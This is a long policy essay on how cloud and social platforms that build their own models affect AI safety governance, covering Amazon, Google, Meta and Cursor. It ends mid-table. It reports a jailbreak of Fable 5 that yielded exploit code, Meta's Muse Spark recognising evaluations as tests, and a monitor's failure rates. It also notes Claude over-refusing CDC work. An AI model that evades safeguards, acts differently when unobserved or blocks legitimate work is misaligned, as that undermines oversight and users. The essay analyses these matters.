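Amazon signed the Seoul commitments and wrote its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* to meet them. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, commented on the framework during drafting. The framework sets "critical capability thresholds" in three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and automated AI research that could make such threats worse. Amazon promises not to deploy a frontier model that exceeds a threshold unless it has added suitable safeguards.

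Amazon has published evaluations of Nova Premier and the later Nova 2.0 Lite in all three areas. It used automated benchmarks, attacks by experts, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help. Amazon says in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a report for an international transparency scheme, that it tests each model's maximum capabilities. This is the right approach for weapons risks, because a model that usually refuses may still have the knowledge an attacker wants.

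These evaluations are some of the best evidence that safety practices spread when a platform builds its own models. Microsoft's release of MAI Thinking 1 didn't include structured tests of dangerous capabilities, while Amazon ran them on a model it sells as "Lite". But that model, Nova 2.0 Lite, was one of the most capable reasoning models in its series, so the tests don't show that Amazon evaluates every small model this way. Amazon also ran the evaluations and judged the results itself.

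### Who watches for misuse on Bedrock

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training it to behave well, running safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity as it happens, and requiring customers to accept a usage policy. For its Fable 5 model, Anthropic also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, whereas Siri's servers keep no such record.

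Amazon runs the models on Bedrock. It has told customers that the models' developers can't see customers' prompts or the models' answers, and that Amazon's automated systems look for abuse. Customers who use Claude there must follow both Amazon's rules and Anthropic's. Anthropic therefore has the right to set limits but relies on Amazon to notice when someone breaks them.

Moving a Bedrock customer from Claude to Nova may therefore affect misuse detection less than it first appears, since Amazon already did much of the monitoring. The larger change is that Amazon would decide what the model refuses and which uses the contract forbids.

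Anthropic had even less oversight of Claude Gov, the version it made for national security agencies, which use it through partner platforms. The software gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores, and the monitoring couldn't block anything. Only a contract bound agencies to the usage policy, and Anthropic might never have found out if one broke it.

The refusals that Anthropic trains into a model work without monitoring, but they can block legitimate users. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that commercial Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. A trained refusal applies no matter who is asking. A contract can make an exception for a disease laboratory, but someone has to enforce it.

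### The Pentagon contract

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov in March 2025. Anthropic's policy for this work already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and to give its contractors the same terms. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

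Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company banned the use of Claude in lethal autonomous warfare because Claude was not reliable enough and a mistake could be grave. He said the surveillance ban was partly for legal reasons, because AI makes possible things that existing law did not anticipate. He added that surveillance work might lead Claude to collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

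On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. He was thus threatening to treat Claude either as dangerous or as essential. Hegseth also told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it.

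Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all defence contractors, so the ban, taken literally, would have stopped them from hosting Claude. They evidently kept hosting it, because Anthropic was still selling its newest models through all three in June. TechNet (2026) and other trade associations, whose members include large cloud companies, supported Anthropic in court.

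OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Hegseth had ordered in January that every AI contract allow "any lawful use", so OpenAI's probably does, though it may contain other restrictions. If it allows the uses that Anthropic refused, Anthropic's refusal mainly changed which company's models would be available for them.

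Two courts then reached different conclusions about what the government could do. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair process. She struck down both the ban on contractors and the supply chain label. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check," Lin wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The government had suggested that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, but later conceded that the company had no such access.

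On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate label that the department had issued under a different law. The court found "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas had worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted. Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, called the label "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

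Neither ruling would make the department buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its AI vendor, and MeriTalk reported that it kept moving away from Anthropic after she ruled. In March, the department had ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The refusal still caused the department difficulty, because a substitute was available but probably not an equally good one that it could use immediately. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and his officials kept negotiating after they had labelled Anthropic a risk. The department also wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while it found replacements.

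### Mythos for selected partners

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 12 technology and financial companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, so they could repair their own systems before attackers had similar tools. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that about 40 more American software companies joined later.

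Holding the model back made a difference because companies without access could use a weaker model but couldn't buy the same capability from another lab. Even in June, an administration official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos' level (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

The benefit depends on how long the lead lasts. Suppose the partners repair 15% of their remaining serious flaws each month. After one month, 85% would remain for an attacker with a similar model to find, but after six months only 38% would. The lead may have been short. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which suggests that officials thought another lab was catching up.

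A restricted release also becomes less restricted as more organisations join. Anthropic later gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and officials approved it. The Washington Post then reported that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A person close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off one such company when the government asked. It could do this because it still controlled access to the model, whereas if it had handed over the weights, it could only have asked for them back.

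Glasswing also let Amazon and Microsoft use Mythos on their own software months before most customers and smaller rivals could get anything similar. That was sensible, since a flaw in a major cloud service can affect millions of people. But early access gives a platform a reason to stay on good terms with the lab, even if it is building its own models.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners, while Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Amazon's researchers soon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

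Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. Then, on 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about all the leading labs' models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

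According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models. Anthropic declined. That evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off all users' access to the models by about 10 p.m.

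Each side thought the other had been unreasonable. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and paused access. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, said the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that people defending a system normally ask. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, doubted that export law covered a model that users reach only through an interface.

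Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the strongest argument against the order. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese lab. If so, blocking Fable 5 did almost nothing to keep that ability from attackers. The government could still reasonably fear that someone who got past the safeguards once might later reach more dangerous abilities.

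The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic brought back Fable 5 on 1 July with a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic's software sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It therefore chooses the model for those requests on safety grounds, whereas routers usually choose by price.

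Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to rate jailbreaks. Their draft rates a technique on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would probably have scored low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same thing.

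Before the order, Amazon could decide whether to offer Fable 5 on Bedrock, but its investment of at least $13 billion evidently didn't let it stop Anthropic from selling the model elsewhere. Hart and Moore's distinction between a claim on profits and control of an asset fits this well. Jassy's phone calls had more effect than Amazon's shares, though nobody has shown that he wanted the government to withdraw the model.

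The episode is also an example of the second review a platform gives up when it builds its own model. Amazon's researchers could report a fault in Fable 5 to Anthropic and to officials, but they would report one in a new Nova model to their own managers. But a supplier's rivals may exaggerate its faults. Amazon has a reason to do so because it sells competing models, and a reason not to because it has a large stake in Anthropic.

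The government has kept much of the power it used in June. OpenAI waited for approval before the wider release of GPT-5.6 in July, and the administration completed a framework for such releases in August without publishing it. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers. The official who spoke to Axios in June said any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. Unless the unpublished framework sets a lower threshold, a platform could avoid this review by replacing a lab's best model with a weaker one of its own.

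### When a refusal changes the outcome

A customer will usually accept a lab's limits if leaving would cost more than the forbidden uses are worth. Let A be the customer's yearly loss from using a worse model for its ordinary work, S the yearly cost of switching, and U the yearly value of the forbidden uses if another supplier allows them. The customer stays if A + S > U.

| Situation | A | S | U | Customer's choice |
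|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab is well ahead | $80m | $30m | $100m | Stays and accepts the limits |
| A rival closes half the gap | $40m | $30m | $100m | Leaves |
| A router makes switching cheap | $80m | $5m | $100m | Leaves |
| Every rival sets the same limits | $80m | $30m | $0 | Stays and accepts the limits |

A platform's own model can therefore weaken the lab's position even if it is worse than the lab's. In the third row, the customer leaves even though the lab's model would be worth $80 million a year more to it for ordinary work.

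The Pentagon had other suppliers and seems to have valued the principle as well as the uses themselves. Anthropic's lead was too small to make the Pentagon give way. Mythos was closer to the first row, because organisations outside Glasswing could not get the same ability elsewhere. Anthropic could therefore decide who had it, at least for a few months.

A refusal has more effect if other suppliers join in, but they are less likely to all refuse as their number grows. If five companies could each do a job and each had an independent 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all five refused would be 33%. Adding a platform with its own model as a sixth supplier would lower that to 26%. Real decisions aren't independent, since a company may refuse because others have, or accept because it saw what happened to Anthropic.

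A lab can also make a refusal matter by explaining it. The public and Congress learned from Anthropic's dispute that the military wanted to remove limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which they might not have learned if Anthropic had quietly made the sale. If Claude is too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare and its replacement is equally unreliable, refusing won't prevent accidents, but explaining why at least warns the buyer.

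In most cases of misuse, the customer is a person with bad intentions rather than a government department. To refuse such a customer effectively, the lab must be able to enforce its refusal, which is easiest when it runs the model itself.

### Whether a private supplier should have a veto

Hegseth's objection has some force. An elected government is accountable for how it fights wars, while Anthropic's executives are not. A department would also take a serious risk by relying on software that a supplier could switch off during an operation. Writing for the majority in the Washington case, Katsas held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the Secretary's job.

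The objection is much stronger against a supplier that interferes with operations than against one that declines a contract. Anthropic set its limits in advance, had no way to switch off Claude Gov, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Amodei also accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic claimed the right to choose what it sold, which most companies have, but not the right to stop the government from buying the same thing from someone else.

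The case against private control is stronger when a company releases something that could harm everyone. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, from the AI news site Transformer, argues that companies should not decide which risks society has to bear. But it calls the June order arbitrary because officials had no agreed threshold or formal testing process. Anthropic similarly wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair and transparent process.

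The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, warns that a president with sole control over model releases could favour friendly companies or punish critics. It proposes a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. That seems better than leaving the decision to a lab or the White House alone. The power would also need to cover platforms, because if Amazon replaced Claude with Nova, the decision would only move from one private company to another.

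## Google and Meta: when the platform owns the lab

Google owns DeepMind, the lab that develops Gemini, and Meta trains its main models in its own research division. Both can release a model without asking another company. Microsoft and Amazon could do the same if they replaced all the models they license with their own. DeepMind's founders asked for safety terms before they joined Google, so its history also shows what can happen to such terms after a sale.

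### What became of DeepMind's terms

DeepMind was a London company with a few dozen staff and no products when Google bought it in 2014. *谷歌AI，杯酒释兵权* (版君 and 画画, 2026) puts the price at £400 million and lists three conditions that co-founder Demis Hassabis obtained: DeepMind would stay in London, have an independent ethics board, and never work directly for Google's advertising business. Press reports from 2014 also mention the ethics board. Google never published a list of the board's members or any of its decisions.

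The promise was hard to enforce. In Grossman and Hart's terms, Google had bought the right to make every decision the contract left open. DeepMind's founders had the most reason to insist on the board, but they now worked for Google and could do little except threaten to leave.

DeepMind's medical work had a more visible check. In 2016 the company invited a panel of outside experts to review its projects with British hospitals and publish what they found. Two years later Google moved the team behind DeepMind's hospital app into its own health division, and the panel ended.

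DeepMind's leaders also spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they wanted a legal structure like a non-profit's, because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks that spring.

The success of ChatGPT gave Google a commercial reason to integrate DeepMind more closely. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other leading AI group, and put Hassabis in charge. In Google's announcement, chief executive Sundar Pichai wrote that the new unit's research would "help power the next generation of our products and services". The team behind the Gemini app joined DeepMind in 2024, partly to "enable fast deployment of our new models", according to Google's *The AI opportunity*. In June 2025 DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also became Google's chief AI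 architect, to lead AI-powered product development (Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025)).

Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive on 5 August 2026 to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports to Pichai (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Nobody replaced Hassabis as chief executive. Employees told Fortune (2026) that the change moved power back to Google's California headquarters.

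Hassabis himself accepted some of the loss of independence. The 2014 sale reportedly included a ban on military uses of DeepMind's technology. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. The ethics board is not known to have stopped any product, so it is hard to say how much protection disappeared with it. But with the legal structure it wanted, DeepMind would have had more power than it has now to refuse if its executives and Google's disagreed about a dangerous model.

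### What Google's framework requires

Google voluntarily published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, days before the Seoul commitments required such a policy (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*). It was the third frontier developer to adopt one, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version. Google DeepMind lists later versions from February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026.

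The framework centers on critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. Google tests models for early signs that they are approaching a level, so it has time to prepare. If a model reaches one, Google can protect the weights better against theft and make the model harder to misuse. Under the 2025 versions, staff also had to write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body had to approve it before release.

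Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four areas of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation. It also describes an exploratory approach to misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The April 2026 version combined misalignment with AI research and added a second set of capability levels and a stricter security standard.

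The framework is weaker on who decides. In the February 2025 version, Google named three internal councils that might review its response to a dangerous model. Version 3.1 has a governance section, but the commentary on it calls the section "thin" and notes that the framework still depends on Google's own judgement. Microsoft's framework also depends on the company's own judgement. In the February 2025 version, Google also warned that it might not follow its own protocols if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. That is understandable, since a careful developer may simply lose customers to a careless one, but it means the promise could weaken when competition is strongest.

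### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model, but did not publish a model card or any other safety report with it. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke the promises Google had made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. The model seemed capable enough for those promises to apply, since Google advertised that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

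Google replied that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety beforehand, and that it would publish a model card later. The dispute was therefore more about publishing the tests than running them. But "experimental" understated how widely Google had released the model, which was free to every Gemini app user within a week of the launch.

In mid-April, Google published a short model card that Kevin Bankston, an AI policy expert, called meagre. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) says the company publishes one detailed technical report for each family of models, after the family becomes generally available. According to Fortune, Bankston worried that under this policy Google would publish no separate results for versions adapted to coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original. In August, 60 British parliamentarians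 signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, but Google said it was keeping them.

Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), came out on 17 June, 84 days after the model's launch. It records that the model had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, so a later version might reach the critical level within months. The model had not reached that level itself. Publishing the report earlier would probably not have changed whether Google released the model, but it would have let outsiders check Google's reasoning while the model was new.

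Competition is a plausible reason for the delay. Google was trying to overtake OpenAI, and its co-founder Sergey Brin had told staff that February to speed up and to stop loading products with filters. But platform ownership is not to blame, because OpenAI, an independent lab, released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

### How Google released Gemini 4

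Google documented its next generations of models much faster. It published the framework report on Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the same month as the model. It released Gemini 4 Argon in phases. On 30 September 2026, it gave the model to vetted cybersecurity organisations while it was "still hardening safeguards" against cyberattacks and weapons development (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*). Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access to models.

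General release followed on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*). Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described the safety work the same day. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, compared with about six for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. It covers loss of control, independent tests of weapons, cyber and manipulation risks, and whether the model noticed that it was being tested or deliberately did badly. Google also waited 13 days with its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which it announced on 28 October and made generally available on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

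The phased release is good evidence that a platform will delay a product for safety even when it is behind its competitors. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) called the model a potentially "huge catch-up" for Google, so the company had a reason not to wait. But the delay was only two weeks, and the first group was large. Google gave out the model through the Fairwind Program, which had more than 650 member organisations, while Anthropic's list for Mythos had 111 when it went to the government. If each organisation had an independent 0.1% chance of letting an attacker in, the chance of at least one breach would be about 10% with 111 organisations and 48% with 650.

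Fairwind members and Google's internal teams also received a version without the cyber safeguards, and thousands of Google employees were using Argon before the public could. A platform that owns its lab is itself a large customer for the model, with valuable code and systems for it to work on. Google can therefore find problems before a general release, but much of the early risk arises where outsiders can't see it. According to Riley, separate monitors tracked the model's reasoning and actions and could stop it if it went beyond what the user intended.

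Changes in the law are at least as likely as a change in attitude to explain the better documentation. The European and Californian duties both began after Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Google would now take a legal risk if it handled a launch the same way.

### From Llama to Muse

Meta had no licence from a lab to replace, and it built its own models partly to avoid needing one. In an open letter in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and argued that Meta should never depend on a competitor's closed AI model. Meta's experience with Apple had taught it to fear hold-up by an AI supplier.

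The letter also explained why Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it lost little when other companies used Llama for free, and it gained from their improvements. The largest Llama model released that month had 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the level at which European law presumes systemic risk. Once people had downloaded the model, Meta could not monitor how they used it or take it back.

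Meta's Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025. Fortune noted that its model card was about as short as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that safety experts had criticised both. Meta then paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence lab. In July Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly.

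Meta looked to other companies for AI while it rebuilt its own. The Information reported in August 2025 that Meta executives had discussed using models from Google or OpenAI in Meta's apps as a stopgap, and that its engineers already used Anthropic's models to write code. Meta also licensed technology from the image company Midjourney that month. Meta had set out to avoid depending on other companies, but was willing to accept some dependence when its own model fell behind, although it apparently never ran its main assistant on a rival's model.

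Muse Spark, the new lab's first model, came out in April 2026, and Meta did not release its weights. This gave Meta back the control it had given up with Llama, but it also means outside researchers cannot study the model's internals as they could with Llama.

On 8 September Meta launched an agent, also called Muse, that runs on Muse Spark. It can send email and shop for its users, who must be at least 18 (ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026)). Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts (CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026)). An independent lab would struggle to reach that many people so quickly with a new agent.

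Meta's Muse agent works inside a private virtual machine, and a second agent, Sentinel, checks that it does nothing the user hasn't approved (Schenck, 2026, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*). Suppose users give Muse 1 million tasks a day and it attempts something unapproved in one of every 10,000. Sentinel would let through five of those 100 daily attempts if it stopped 95% of them, but 30 if it shared some of Muse's blind spots and stopped only 70%. Because Meta built both agents, it would be worth having someone else measure the share of attempts Sentinel stops.

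### Meta's own rules and the European code

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, a week before the deadline set at the AI Seoul Summit. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta started from disasters it wanted to prevent, worked out how someone might cause each one, and asked how much a model would help them do it.

| Risk level | What the model would do | Meta's response |
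|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Gives no significant help with a disaster | Can release it with suitable safeguards |
| High | Gives significant help but isn't enough to make the disaster possible | Keeps it internal until safeguards lower the risk |
| Critical | Makes possible a disaster that would not be possible without it | Stops development and protects the model |

Meta's rule for critical risk was strict on paper, since Meta promised to stop work on a model and not only delay its release. But the rule covered only models that would "uniquely enable" a disaster, so it might not have applied to a model that did what a competitor's could already do. Senior managers at Meta made the decision.

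For Muse Spark, Meta used a newer policy, its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which also covers loss of control. It published a Safety & Preparedness Report on the model, one of the documents that *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* compares. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI systems for deception, examined a near-final version. Meta reported that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any other model Apollo had studied. Good test results are therefore less reassuring, because the model might behave differently when it thinks no one is testing it. Meta deserves credit for publishing this awkward finding, but only Meta could decide how to respond to it, and after investigating, it concluded that the finding was no reason to delay the release.

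Meta differs most clearly from Google in refusing to sign the European Code of Practice. In July 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He cited more than 40 large European companies that had asked for a delay. Some of them would have been Llama customers, so it was reasonable to argue that heavy rules could hurt European firms too. But Google signed the code even though it also had complaints about it.

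Meta must still obey the Act, but it never promised to follow the code's detailed procedures for testing and reporting, so outsiders have fewer commitments to hold it to. Amazon and Microsoft are also platforms that train their own models, and both signed the code, so being such a platform doesn't explain Meta's refusal to sign.

### Who can delay a launch

| | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Who trains the main models | Google DeepMind | Meta's superintelligence lab |
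| Who approves a release | Internal review bodies and executives | Senior managers |
| Who holds the most shareholder votes | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, about half | Mark Zuckerberg, about 60% |
| Outside tests of a recent model | Yes, for Gemini 4 Argon | Yes, for Muse Spark |
| European Code of Practice | Signed | Refused |

At both companies, safety staff can recommend a delay, but someone who is also responsible for the product can overrule them. At Google, Kavukcuoglu leads the development of Gemini and announces its releases. At Meta, Zuckerberg can outvote all other shareholders combined, so the board would struggle to stop him from releasing a model. Outside testers have no veto at either company, though a government might have one in an emergency.

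Both companies have held models back, most often because they weren't good enough. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months past its June target when Hassabis stepped down. Meta repeatedly postponed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. A company that can delay a launch by months for quality can also delay one for safety. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so a late model is a less immediate threat to them than to a lab that depends on selling models. But Google's delays brought criticism and departures. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) quotes one former engineer who said the company was finished. Google did not link the change of leaders to late models. Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026) describes Brin's efforts to motivate staff again.

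### What a large company adds

Google's main contribution to safety has been people and the means to use their work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is a research plan by 30 people who had all worked at Google DeepMind. It proposed training a model to behave well, and also monitoring it and restricting its access in case the training failed. Google put that idea into a product with Argon's monitors about 18 months later. Anca Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa, who wrote Google's account of Argon's safety, also co-wrote the plan. This is the best evidence that integration has helped, because the same people could do the research and see it through to a release. Anthropic and OpenAI also apply their own safety research, so any company with both safety researchers and model developers can get this benefit, but a platform that only buys models can't.

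Google can also protect weights in ways that most labs can't. It designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, so it can train and serve Gemini without giving a copy to another cloud company. Each additional host is another place from which someone could steal a model. Google supplies Apple, which shows that it will still provide its technology to other companies when the terms suit it.

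However, a large company can move its safety staff. In early September 2026, Google transferred its AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, the department that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that some employees feared the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also raises concerns about the team's access. There is a case for moving reviewers out of the division whose work they review, but it would be more convincing if their new department had less interest in Google's public image. Argon's long safety report came out the month after the transfer, but the team would have done much of the work for it beforehand.

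Meta's experience suggests that a large compliance staff can approve bad decisions. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal document that allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, and within about two weeks announced new limits on what its chatbots would discuss with teenagers.

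Such a company also has more to lose in court. Meta paid $5 billion in a 2019 privacy settlement that also requires it to review new products for privacy risks before launch. Few AI labs have had such a duty. But it is harder for the law to require that reviews be careful. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, including some on AI safety. Meta replied that people would still judge new and complicated cases.

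The maximum penalty under European law is 3% of turnover, which on 2024 revenue would be about $10.5 billion for Google's parent, Alphabet, and $4.9 billion for Meta. California can demand at most $1 million for a single violation, equal to about a minute and a half of Alphabet's 2024 revenue.

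## Coding tools and other apps that adapt open models

A company with far less money than Google or Meta can still have its own model by downloading an open-weight model, training it further on data from its product, and running it on rented servers. But the further training can weaken the model's original safety training, and the company may not check whether it has. Cursor, an AI coding tool, is the most detailed public example of adapting an open model.

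### Why coding tools wanted their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI sell models to Cursor and compete with it through their own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) points out that the labs' cheap flat-rate plans leave Cursor little room to set its prices. Suppose a programmer uses $60 of tokens a month at the labs' prices, and a lab offers unlimited use for $20. If Cursor matched the offer, it would lose $40 a month on that customer, while the lab would lose money only if the computing cost it more than $20.

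A supplier can also restrict access to its model. Windsurf, a competing coding tool, relied heavily on Claude, but Anthropic restricted its access in 2025 when OpenAI moved to buy the company, according to IDC (2026), a market research firm. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said it got less than five days' notice. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. This wasn't quite hold-up, because Anthropic wasn't asking for better terms. OpenAI never completed the purchase, but Windsurf had already lost much of its supply.

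Cursor had a similar problem a year later. On 14 August 2026, SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI lab xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor's developer, Anysphere, for $60 billion in shares. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would withhold its next model, Astra. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says that the contract let it cancel after a change of ownership, and that Musk's companies had broken its terms before. Shah and Kalia's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Anthropic, which has a partnership with SpaceX, instead planned more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. IDC's suggestion that Anthropic wanted to keep its access to SpaceX's computers is plausible.

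OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice that it would stop supplying models, the longest notice their contract allowed. European rules on switching cloud providers would not have helped Cursor, because they protect only customers who choose to leave a provider (The Next Web, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, 2026).

OpenAI eventually extended the deadline and announced a new agreement on 2 December. Its models, including Astra, will stay in Cursor, which SpaceX renamed Grok Build that week. The deal also adds stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). One of OpenAI's complaints was that xAI had broken its terms of service, so these protections may do more for OpenAI's business than for public safety. SpaceX agreed to them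 even though it had its own models, which suggests it still needed OpenAI's.

### How Cursor made Composer

Cursor released Composer 2, its own coding model, in March 2026. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Chan, Shalaby, Wettig and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor compared three Chinese open-weight models on their knowledge of programming, their ability to keep track of changes and how well they predicted Cursor's own code. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, as its base. Kimi K2.5 has about 1 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion for each token, close in size to Microsoft's MAI Thinking 1.

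The team first continued Kimi's original training on a large collection of mostly code. It then trained the model to handle up to 256,000 tokens at once and finished this stage with a short round of targeted coding tasks. Next, it used reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, where the model could search files, edit them and run commands with the same tools as in the real product. The team rewarded correct, concise code and penalised annoying behaviour, such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished.

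The table shows scores from Cursor's own test setup, with the developers' published scores in brackets. The Terminal-Bench figure for Claude comes from that benchmark's public leaderboard.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
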